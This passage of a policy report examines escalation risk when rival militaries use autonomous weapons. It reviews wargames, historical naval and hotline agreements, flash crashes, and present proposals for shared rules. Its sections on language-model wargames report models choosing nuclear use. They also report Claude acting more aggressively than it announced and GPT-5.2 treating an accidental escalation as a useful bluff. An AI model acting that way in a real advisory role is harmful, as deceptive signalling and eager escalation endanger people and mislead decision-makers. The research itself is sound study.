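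Schwartz and Horowitz also surveyed 117 members of Parliament. The MPs were about nine points less willing to cross the line when the threat was automatic, yet they put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39% in both versions. They may have felt less sure of that estimate when a machine was in control, or thought that voters would more easily forgive them for backing down.

These results complicate the case for disclosure, because once B knows A's rule, A could use it to scare B's boats out of the strait. A government that finds such threats effective has a reason to advertise its permissive rule and little reason to change it. However, the respondents were reacting to a threat before any shot had been fired, so the surveys don't show whether people would forgive a machine's mistake.

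### An AI weapon that misfires

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a wargame in which 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised an American president during a standoff between an aircraft carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Each team recommended rules of engagement for a new AI weapon. The president then used the weapon regardless of the team's recommendation, and it misfired, causing casualties among the Chinese crews. The team then had to plan a response to China's reaction.

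The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy and its crew's level of training. Neither had a statistically detectable effect on the teams' choices, though a sample of 48 teams could easily be too small to detect a modest effect. The teams did respond to whether China wanted to escalate or preserve the status quo.

Every team played the American side, whose weapon had misfired, and nobody played the Chinese officers who had to decide whether the Americans had meant it. The game therefore provides little evidence about misreading. The rules of engagement that each team wrote also did not affect what happened next, so the game cannot show whether better rules would have helped.

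Lamparth and colleagues then had language models play the same American teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as people did, while the newer GPT-4 matched people on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed with one another, and describing them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices. These models are now old, but the results are a reason not to treat simulated officers as substitutes for real ones.

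### Games between language models

In another early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. They tested five models in three starting situations, with ten runs of each. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, even when no conflict had begun.

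Nuclear attacks made up between 0.1% and 0.2% of actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, about 7% of actions by a version of GPT-4 without safety training, and none of the actions by GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. In one case, the reasoning generated by the version without safety training was "We have it! Let's use it." All eight countries in a run used the same model, so the study did not test how different models would interact.

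Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested that with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two nuclear-armed states that Payne based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

On each turn, each side announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that acted more forcefully generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

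At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of games. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

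No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident escalated an already extreme action. Each nuclear-level choice carried a 5% to 15% chance of such an accident, and only the side that had made the choice knew the escalation was accidental.

This is the closest any of these simulations comes to the shot in the strait, and the models did not always treat the confusion as a problem to fix. After one accident, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent might now believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably, and described this as an opportunity. If a faulty patrol boat had frightened B, A's admirals might also be tempted not to explain the fault, because doing so would give up the advantage.

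A rival's past behaviour can also be badly misleading. In games without a stated deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and never won. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75%. On the final turn of one of these games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint and predicted a conventional offensive, just before GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenarios' other features.

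Models sometimes judged an opponent by their own habits. Claude often acted more aggressively than it had announced, apparently on purpose, but GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration". B's staff make a similar mistake when they assume that A's weapons, like their own, need an officer's order.

Pairing a model with a copy of itself did not reliably prevent escalation. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, but a game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. Each model played itself only once, but the contrast suggests that a model's own tendencies may matter more than whether its opponent shares them. That would fit the third possible cause of war, a rule that is dangerous whatever the other side does.

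### When rivals rely on different advisers

Payne does not suggest that governments should let language models make nuclear decisions. A more likely danger is that the models shape the options officials see. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) measured how eight models advise on nuclear policy. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied the state seeking advice and some of the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to each model five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

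In the 76 escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, a threat of force or the use of force, either conventional or nuclear. The share of answers recommending nuclear threats or use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers recommended threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers.

This rate of nuclear use is far lower than the rate in Payne's games, partly because it is measured per choice rather than per game. One of Payne's games lasted about 16 turns, or 31 choices by the two sides together. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include it. The rest of the gap probably arises because Payne's games had a live opponent and rewarded the side that escalated further.

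Suppose one of two nuclear-armed rivals consulted GLM and the other consulted ERNIE. Officials used to ERNIE's advice would see a nuclear threat as an unusual and serious step. If the other government made a threat because GLM recommends them fairly readily, these officials could overestimate how close it was to attacking, even though they knew exactly what it had done.

Both governments could use the same model and receive different advice. Averaged across the models, nuclear options made up 31% of answers when the state asking was North Korea and 10% when it was the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since the two countries have different forces and doctrines, and the benchmark does not count it as bias. But it means American officials could not learn what advice Pyongyang was getting from a model by asking the same model for advice themselves.

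A single answer is weak evidence of what a model would recommend if asked again. When models received the same escalation prompt five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek gave five matching answers to 25% of prompts and Gemini to 72%. Gemini's greater consistency did not mean restraint, since it also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model.

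How much this matters depends on whether officers follow the software's advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a target identification task, then let them change their answers after receiving advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. The researchers think military training may explain this but could not prove it. If they are right, an adviser's bad tendencies would have less influence on a well-trained staff, though advice in a classroom exercise is much easier to question than a warning in a crisis.

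### An experiment that would separate the causes

The studies varied many things that matter in a crisis, but not the combination of the two sides' rules.

| Study | What varied | Why it does not isolate differing rules |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Autonomy settings | Players chose the settings themselves |
| Sacks (theory only) | Reliability of the weapons; what the rival knows | One side is always automated and the other always crewed |
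| Tarraf and colleagues | Forces with and without AI-enabled vehicles | Examined combat, not escalation |
| Lin-Greenberg, in The Forge | Loss of a drone or a crewed aircraft | Varied the victim, not who may fire |
| CSIS | Knowledge of the rival's AI | The rival followed the same script every time |
| Schwartz and Horowitz | Human or machine control of a Russian launch | British rules stayed fixed, and respondents always knew Russia's |
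| Lamparth and colleagues | Weapon accuracy, crew training, China's aims | Teams set only American rules, which had no later effect |
| Rivera and colleagues | Model and starting situation | Every country in a run used the same model |
| Payne | Pairing of models and scenario | The two states had the same pair of differing doctrines in every game |
| Jensen and colleagues | Model, state seeking advice, wording | No opponent |
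| Kahn and colleagues | Advice from an algorithm or a person | No opponent |

A better experiment could use two fictional navies, each with either a strict rule, under which a person must approve every shot, or a permissive one, under which a patrol boat may fire in self-defence without that approval. This gives four possible pairs of rules. Researchers would test each pair twice, once with both rules disclosed and once with each navy's rule hidden from the other, and randomly assign teams to the eight versions.

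In every game, a patrol boat from one navy would fire on the other navy's crewed boat. In some games a commander would have ordered the attack, and in others the shot would be a mistake. The team under fire would estimate the chance that the shot was deliberate, then decide whether to telephone, wait or strike back. Some of the attacks need to be deliberate, because otherwise a team that never responded would look ideal. In games where the other navy's rule is hidden, teams should also write down which rule they think it follows, because some will guess correctly.

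Researchers would measure the effect of not knowing the other navy's rule by comparing games with the same pair of rules, hidden in one and disclosed in the other. To find a dangerous rule, they would change one navy's rule, keep the other's fixed and disclose both.

Researchers can estimate the effect of the difference itself by comparing games with mismatched rules to the average for games with matched rules. Suppose that, with everything disclosed, teams retaliated against mistaken shots in 40% of games when both rules were permissive and in 20% when both were strict, for an average of 30%. If they retaliated in 50% of the mismatched games, the mismatch would have added 20 percentage points, whereas a rate of 30% would mean it had added nothing. These percentages describe what happens after a mistaken shot, so researchers would also need to know how often each rule produces one.

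Such an experiment would be expensive because researchers would need about 90 teams on each side of the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in retaliation from 30% to 50%. Lamparth and colleagues had 48 teams in total. Starting with a scripted opponent, as CSIS did, would be cheaper, and researchers could add live opponents later to see whether each side's replies provoke the other. They could also use language models to run thousands of trial games and discard scenarios in which every player makes the same choice, but the final games would still need people.

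### How much weight the results can bear

Most of these studies are small. Claude never reached all-out nuclear war in Payne's tournament, but it played only 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself. Even if its true rate were 19%, it would have about a one in twenty chance of avoiding all-out war in all 14. The benchmark has enough answers to measure how models respond to its own prompts, but its 380,000 answers cover only 151 scenarios. Two experts wrote all of the scenarios, and no experts answered them for comparison.

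A more serious objection is that the games encourage escalation. Payne's rules gave territory to the more forceful side, and CSIS's scripted rival became more violent whatever the players did. The absolute rates of nuclear use therefore predict poorly what governments would do. Comparisons within each study are more reliable, because both groups in the CSIS game faced the same script and all of Payne's models played under the same rules. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon, so Payne's rules did not make nuclear use inevitable.

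Nobody in these games risked dying or losing a country. The West Point cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1% of a course. Real fear might make leaders more careful, as it arguably did in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, or make them strike sooner, and the games can't show which. Using experienced officials as players adds knowledge of procedure but not that fear. Payne suggests that the taboo against using nuclear weapons may depend partly on an emotional horror that language models lack.

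Newer models have replaced the ones in all of these studies, and their results show no simple trend to extrapolate. GPT-4 never used a nuclear weapon in the 2024 simulation by Rivera and colleagues, while the more capable models of 2026 used them in most of Payne's games. The games differed too much to show that models have become more dangerous. GPT-5.2, which took part in both 2026 studies, used tactical nuclear weapons in every game it played with a deadline, but recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to the benchmark's escalation scenarios.

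## How earlier shared rules worked

During the 1960s, American and Soviet warships deliberately bumped one another, and their aircraft made mock attacks on each other's ships. In May 1968, a Soviet Tu-16 bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea during repeated close passes by the carrier USS Essex, killing the bomber's crew. In 1972, the two governments agreed on a common procedure for such encounters, but each navy kept its own weapons, rules of engagement and chain of command.

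### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

John Warner, the US Navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, commander of the Soviet navy, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes its terms. Captains had to obey the international rules for preventing collisions and stay well clear of one another, even when shadowing a ship to spy on it. They had to keep out of the way of formations and of ships launching aircraft or refuelling. They also had to announce their manoeuvres with agreed signals and signal when submarines were exercising beneath them.

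The agreement banned simulated attacks, launching objects towards a passing ship and shining lights on its bridge. Pilots could not perform aerobatics over ships. Each government had to warn sailors and pilots of anything dangerous it planned to do on the high seas.

The ban on mock attacks removed most of the harmless reasons for aiming a gun at another ship. Encounters became safer, but aiming a gun became more alarming, so the navies needed a way to explain the times it still happened. They complained to each other through naval attachés, the officers posted to their embassies, and met every year to review incidents.

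The agreement set no minimum distance in metres, so a captain had to judge what was safe given the sea and visibility. A's patrol boat could not follow such a rule until programmers turned "well clear" into a number, and B's captains might have a different number in mind.

#### Did incidents fall?

Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from a hundred a year to forty within two years, citing an article by Eric McVadon, a retired American rear admiral. Pedrozo does not define an incident. Bogart's *Incidents at Sea* reviews a book by the naval historian David Winkler that lists some 250 adversarial encounters. A hundred incidents a year would reach that total in two and a half years, so the annual figures probably include many minor events that Winkler left out.

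Some of the fall in incidents might have happened without the naval agreement. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*, Winkler attributed the incidents of the 1960s to the growth of the Soviet navy and the war in Vietnam, which brought the two fleets close together. American forces left Vietnam in 1973. Relations were also improving. The day after the naval agreement, President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed their first agreements limiting nuclear arms, and leaders who want better relations can order their captains to avoid incidents without any naval agreement. But the Soviet navy kept growing after 1972, which should have produced more encounters.

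A better test came when relations collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the landing ship USS Harlan County went to watch Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea in April 1980. The Americans complained of six violations in eight days and two more incidents later that month. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual meeting, due in Moscow in May. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the meeting was the proper place to complain about violations, and that the Soviets might treat a postponement as a breach of the agreement.

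The Americans went but declined the lavish entertainment. Their hosts were annoyed and kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. When a Soviet delegation came to Washington in 1981, its outings were to the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden shop in Virginia.

The meetings seem to have changed how both navies behaved. In 1983 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at the yearly talks, "those practices stopped". The Americans had in turn changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. That September, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Soviet navy interfered with American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began With a Lie* (2016) quotes Admiral Sylvester Foley, then commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who recalled that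 the Americans invoked the agreement and told the Soviets to "cut it out", and that the Soviets stopped interfering.

Better relations cannot explain this, because 1983 was one of the most dangerous years of the Cold War. However, the testimony comes from American officials and officers, who had some reason to speak well of an arrangement they ran.

The agreement had less effect when a government wanted a confrontation. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea off Crimea. The Americans believed they had a right to sail through those waters and Moscow disagreed, a dispute that a procedure for avoiding collisions could not settle. Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016) reported that the two navies reaffirmed the agreement in June 2016 after a year of aggressive Russian passes. The U.S. Navy's *Annual INCSEA Consultations* (2021) announced that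 an American admiral would go to Moscow for another round of talks in May 2021.

Nobody can show that the agreement prevented a war, since the two navies had already come through years of incidents without one. If every incident carried the same small risk of war, a fall from a hundred incidents a year to forty would cut the yearly risk by 60%. But the incidents that disappeared may have been mainly deliberate stunts, which experienced captains on both sides understood. Misunderstandings, like the one in the strait, may have been harder to prevent.

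### The hotline and the 1989 agreement

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their leaders' messages travelled. The hotline carried written messages by teleprinter, which gave translators time to work and left less room for mishearing than phone calls would have.

President Johnson used the hotline to Moscow in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces had attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, and American carrier aircraft were flying towards it. Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why they had taken off, so that Moscow would not think the United States was joining the war. He could explain the flight because he knew the reason for it. Even with an equally good line to B, A's admirals might at first be able to say only that nobody had ordered their boat to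 fire.

The Dangerous Military Activities Agreement of 1989 extended the idea to land and air forces. It gave American and Soviet commanders ways to contact each other directly if troops, ships or aircraft strayed across a border. It also restricted the use of lasers that could injure people, and interference with command networks that could cause physical harm. The restriction on interference would matter a great deal to uncrewed forces, because jamming the link to A's patrol boat could leave the boat's software to make every decision. But the agreement took effect only in January 1990, and the Soviet Union broke up less than two years later, so there was little chance to test it between hostile forces.

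### A code for Pacific navies

In December 2013 a Chinese warship crossed close in front of the cruiser USS Cowpens in the South China Sea, and the American crew had to manoeuvre to avoid a collision. The following April, navies from nearly two dozen countries, including China and the United States, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (Marshall, 2014, *Pacific Naval Leaders Agree to Adopt Sea Guidelines*). The near-collision may have helped get the code adopted, but Australia's navy had already drafted the proposal in 1999.

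*洋上での不慮の遭遇をした場合の行動基準(CUES) v1.0* (2019) reproduces the English text of the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea with a Japanese translation. The code is not legally binding. Ships that meet unexpectedly should call each other in English on a standard radio channel, using a short list of set signals. A "prudent commander" would generally avoid aiming guns, missiles or fire-control radars at another ship. Captains may tell each other what they intend to do, but don't have to. The naval forum that adopted the code does not judge disputes about it.

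#### Does it cover uncrewed vessels?

The code's definition of naval aircraft expressly includes uncrewed aircraft, but its definition of a naval ship does not mention uncrewed vessels. That definition covers warships, submarines and "naval auxiliaries", which are other vessels under a military's exclusive control.

A's patrol boat might not count as a warship. The 1958 Convention on the High Seas, printed in English in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), requires a warship to have an officer in command and a crew under naval discipline. *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, an article on the website of the Chinese think tank SCSPI, accuses the United States of trying to rewrite the law by counting maritime drones as warships. However, the code's definition of an auxiliary does not require a crew, so A's boat should qualify as one if it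 is a "vessel". Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* shows that national laws define that word differently.

In December 2016 the Chinese navy picked up an American underwater drone near the Philippines while the ship that had launched it was close by. The United States said the drone was a vessel with sovereign immunity, meaning no other state could lawfully interfere with it. China said its sailors had found an unidentified device and removed it because it endangered shipping. It returned the drone five days later.

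Even if both sides agreed that the code applied, an uncrewed boat might have trouble following it. Someone on shore, or a program, would have to answer the radio in English. The boat might also routinely point a fire-control radar at every vessel that came near, and a vessel's crew could think it was preparing to fire.

#### The record between the United States and China

The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) started well. Zhao (2014) promised that China would "strictly abide" by it in *CUES and Its Significance to Maritime Safety*, a presentation from China's National Defence University. In 2015, US Admiral Michelle Howard called the code a success after the USS Fort Worth used it with a Chinese warship in the South China Sea. According to U.S. Pacific Command, Howard said both crews had behaved professionally.

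Almost any clear code works for two crews that want to avoid trouble. A harder case came in September 2018, when a Chinese destroyer came within about 40 metres of the USS Decatur near a reef that China claims. Both were crewed warships, so the code's definitions covered them. But China objected to the American ship's presence, much as Russia had in the Black Sea. MarineLink had reported in 2015 that the two countries' protocols contained exceptions and that each side sometimes interpreted them differently.

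The code also does not cover civilian law-enforcement vessels, which are involved in most incidents in the East and South China Seas, according to *Code for unplanned encounters at sea and its practical limitations*. In 2009, for example, two Chinese cargo ships directed by Chinese government vessels tried to snag the towed cable of the American surveillance ship USNS Impeccable, then stopped in front of it. Presidents Obama and Xi committed in 2015 to developing standards of behaviour for coast guards, but six years later none existed.

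Pedrozo opposed a US-Chinese version of the 1972 agreement partly for this reason. He also objected that Washington and Moscow had both wanted free access to the oceans, while Beijing wanted to restrict foreign military activity up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. These arguments have held up better than the claim that China's navy was too small to deserve equal treatment, since that navy now has more ships than any other.

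The United States and China hold separate maritime safety talks under a 1998 agreement, but these have proved easier to interrupt than the US-Soviet talks. In August 2022 China cancelled them to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. They resumed in 2024.

### The warning centre that never opened

In January 1995, Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile attack, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. Norway had announced the launch, but the crews had not received the notice. Russian officers could have quickly checked whether it was an attack if they had been sitting beside American officers with US satellite data.

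Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to build the Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. Under the White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000), American and Russian officers would have worked joint shifts there, and each side would have reported the missile launches its sensors detected, almost immediately if possible. The reports would have given the time and area of the launch, the general type of missile and, when known, where and when it would land. Neither side would have had to reveal which satellite or radar had detected the launch.

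The two countries would have begun by exchanging reports on launches of their own long-range missiles and space rockets. Only the third phase would have required reports on other countries' launches, such as the Norwegian one.

U.S. and Russian officers had already sat together in Colorado over the New Year of 2000 in case the millennium computer bug caused false alarms. Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000) describes the plan for a joint centre in Moscow as building on that success. The centre was supposed to open within about a year.

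But the memorandum postponed decisions on whether Russia could tax American equipment and who would pay for any damage. It also barred construction until agreements on damage were in force. According to Fox News, Philip Jamison, a Pentagon official, said in about 2001 that the centre could open for testing at the end of 2002 if diplomats settled both matters within two months. The diplomats did not settle them in that time.

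In 2006 the two governments resolved similar questions for a plutonium disposal project, which raised hopes for the centre. But Arms Control Today's *U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle* quotes unnamed Russian officials who said in 2007 that Moscow would not share sensitive information about its warning systems if the United States put missile interceptors in Poland.

In June 2008 Jamison was still negotiating in Moscow. A leaked cable, the U.S. State Department's *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008), records the Americans' examples of what might go wrong, including a drunken visitor destroying computers and an accident in the car park. The Russian delegation provisionally accepted that neither government would sue the other, but insisted that American contractors buy insurance and be subject to Russian law. Russia invaded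 Georgia less than two months later, and the data exchange centre never opened.

The liability dispute alone does not convincingly explain the delay, because the same governments had resolved the same issue for plutonium. The interceptors cannot explain the first six years. Most likely, neither government wanted the centre badly enough for its leaders to overrule their lawyers. The 1988 agreement to announce missile launches served part of the same purpose and survived, but it required only messages, not a building in either capital.

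### Trading halts in 2010 and 2015

Stock exchanges provide a rare record of fast automated systems interacting under different rules. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Most shares fell roughly in line with the market, but about 14% of securities fell further, some to one cent.

*Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of two US federal regulators, the CFTC and SEC, describes how differently trading venues reacted to that day's sudden fall in share prices. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares whose prices were moving too fast, to give buyers time to arrive. Other venues continued as normal, so sell orders may have gone to them and found hardly any buyers. Two exchanges stopped sending orders to a third, under a rule that let them bypass a venue that repeatedly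 took more than a second to answer. In the futures market, where traders bet on future share prices, an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the main contract for five seconds, and its price began to recover.

The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, said that "disparate trading rules and conventions" had made the May 2010 flash crash worse, according to Euromoney's *FX comment*. The regulators' staff treated this as a hypothesis and noted that some people thought New York's slowdown had helped. Rooney (2010), in *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, explains that their final report traced the crash to a large investor's program that sold futures contracts rapidly. *SEC CFTC Issues Report on May 6 2010* (2010) reprints the lesson that such a program is most dangerous if it ignores the price. The program would have been risky whatever rules the exchanges followed, so the differences between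 their rules may have worsened the crash without causing it.

Regulators soon introduced common pauses. By 2015, every exchange had to halt trading in a share or fund for five minutes if its price stayed outside a set band. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that on that day, after a sell-off in China, the main futures contract had already fallen to its 5% limit before the American exchanges opened. The common rule then caused 1,278 halts. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of them involved 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that trade like shares, an average of more than three halts each.

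A fund is worth roughly what its holdings are worth. When some of those holdings were not trading, traders could not value the fund and offered very low prices, which set off further halts. This does not explain everything, since at least one fund's price swung wildly even though all the shares it held had opened on time. Katten's *Research Note*, a law firm's summary of the SEC study, says the exchanges lacked a uniform approach even under the common rule.

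Militaries could face a similar problem if they agreed that armed drones must stop firing for ten minutes after a first shot. Commanders who relied on those drones to protect their fleet might feel exposed during the pause and send crewed ships instead. The agreement would also have to cover what happens after the pause ends.

The comparison fails on enforcement, because states have no equivalent of the American regulators, who could demand trading records from every side and approve common trading halts within weeks. The exchanges also cancelled trades at prices 60% or more away from those just before the crash, but nobody could undo the deaths on B's boat. Exchanges share an interest in orderly trading, whereas B might keep its weapons running and sink A's while they were paused.

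### Why some agreements lasted

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement and the hotline required little of either side. They used ships, officers and communications equipment that largely existed already, revealed few secrets and did not limit what either military could do in a war. Breaches at sea were also easy to document, because a captain could photograph a gun pointing at the bridge and a delegation could bring the photograph to the next meeting. B's captains could not collect such evidence of a software setting, so a proposal for autonomous weapons based on the 1972 agreement will be easier to check if it governs how close an armed boat may come than if it governs how the boat decides to fire.

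This record partly reflects which agreements governments choose to sign. They tend to sign those they already want to keep, and undemanding agreements are easier to keep. The two navies also had their own reason to cooperate, because collisions endangered their sailors every year, while false missile warnings were rare and mostly secret.

Good relations between governments explain less about whether shared rules worked. The Incidents at Sea talks continued through the invasion of Afghanistan and the crisis of 1983, while the warning centre stalled in the early 2000s, when Washington and Moscow were on much better terms. The wording of a rule also seems to explain less. The US-Chinese code discourages many of the same acts as the 1972 agreement, but it has worked less well between two governments that disagree about where their ships may sail.

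## Present proposals for common baselines

Governments and researchers have proposed at least six kinds of shared rule that could make a war like the one in the strait less likely. These rules would apply at different points between the incident and the war.

| What states would share | Where it would act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | Growth of a conflict into nuclear war | Pledges from the United States, Britain, France and China, but not Russia |
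| Rules on how autonomous systems behave near rivals | Misreading of what a machine does | A proposal only |
| A channel for reporting incidents | Reply before leaders can talk | Announced by the United States and China in September 2026 |
| Testing standards | The faulty act that starts the chain | General, nonbinding pledges |
| Data standards among allies | Misidentification of friendly or civilian craft | Technical standards exist; permission to share often does not |
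| A treaty on autonomous weapons | Differences between national rules | Experts have until 2028 to develop a text, with its legal force undecided |

### Human control of nuclear launch

A promise that people will decide on any nuclear launch matters only at the last stage of escalation, when a conventional conflict might turn nuclear, so it would not have saved B's sailors or A's frigate.

President Biden and President Xi affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to both governments' accounts of the meeting, which use almost the same words. This promise is narrower than the American, British and French pledge of 2022, which also covers actions critical to informing the decision. A president could keep the Lima promise and still order a launch because software had mistaken a research rocket for an attack.

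Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre argue in a 2021 CNAS paper on AI and international stability that a state would lose little if a rival broke a promise to keep people in charge. Most states would make that promise only if they already planned to keep people in charge. The promise may therefore change little, since a government that wanted a system like Perimeter would probably refuse.

They also suggest keeping nuclear weapons off uncrewed submarines and aircraft. In 2021 they knew of no state that deployed nuclear weapons this way. Russia has since announced a test of Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead, so a ban would now require Russia to give up a weapon it has already developed.

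### How machines behave near rivals

An agreement on the conduct of armed machines would help much earlier, by making their behaviour easier to interpret. Horowitz and Scharre's version, an international autonomous incidents agreement, draws on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement and on prize law, which European states developed over several centuries to govern the capture of ships in wartime. Captains then were often out of touch with their governments, as a drone without a radio link is today. Prize law covered which ships captains could attack, how they should mark their own and how they should treat captured crews.

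Under the proposed agreement, militaries could tell one another before sending autonomous systems into disputed areas, and consult when questions arose. Horowitz and Scharre prefer rules that a state harms itself by breaking. The ban on refusing to take prisoners is one such rule, because enemies who cannot surrender will fight to the end.

Under one possible rule, an autonomous vehicle fires only after someone has fired on it. A state could announce this alone, and Horowitz and Scharre think the result could be stable if every state did. In the strait, A's patrol boat would have held its fire during B's sudden turn, and the sailors would have lived. The rule also suits uncrewed boats better than crewed ones, because a navy that takes the first shot loses only a machine. It offers less protection against accidents. If one of A's boats misfired, B's boats could fire back under the rule, and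 A's other boats could then do the same, so an agreement would also need to limit return fire.

Militaries could also mark their vehicles with paint, lights or radio signals to show how autonomous they are. But a navy might give false signals, and many systems can switch between modes. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal a rival trusts but misunderstands could be at least as dangerous as no signal. If B's captains could see from a mark that nobody was aboard, they might also be tempted to sink the boat.

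Keeping autonomous systems out of certain areas would prevent some encounters. States most need such areas in disputed waters, but if A withdrew its boats from the strait, it might appear to concede B's claim. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 dealt with a similar problem by specifying that nothing done under it would strengthen or weaken a territorial claim, and A and B could copy that clause.

The border between India and China provides some evidence that rules on conduct can limit the violence of a clash even when they don't prevent it. Agreements from 1996 and 2005 discourage the use of firearms there. In June 2020 Indian and Chinese soldiers fought mainly with clubs and stones, and at least 24 died. Horowitz and Scharre think the norms behind these agreements probably kept the death toll down.

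No governments are known to have signed an autonomous incidents agreement. The general idea has had some support in the Chinese military. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel, recommended confidence-building measures with the United States, including on military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as an example.

### A channel for incidents

A channel for reporting incidents would let the two sides talk before either responds. The United States and China agreed to create one at a September 2026 summit in Washington. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's announcement of a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a dialogue on risks and benefits. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, both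 governments announced the channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications.

The American announcement does not specify who would answer, how quickly, or what counts as an SI incident. The missing definition could matter a great deal because some autonomous weapons do not use AI, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. If A's patrol boat followed fixed rules about speed and distance, an official could reasonably decide that its shots should be handled through another channel.

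Crisis calls also work only if the other side answers. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined.

A link between capitals may be too slow once machines are exchanging fire. A line between local commanders could carry a simpler message, that A was ordering its boats to stop, long before either government understood what had happened.

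Horowitz and Scharre also see value in direct talks between militaries before anything goes wrong. B's officers could ask how A's new boats would behave in the strait, and A's officers could answer without having to look tough in public. Such talks are hardest to arrange when the two sides distrust each other most.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in the Straits Times, covers the interview. Bessent described the agreement in three ways, which would have different consequences for A's patrol boat.

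| Bessent's description | Would the boat's shots break the rule? |
|---|---|
| "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Probably, unless choosing the boat's settings counts as involvement |
| SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | No, unless one boat's self-defence is a major action |
| "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | No, because people sent the boat on patrol |

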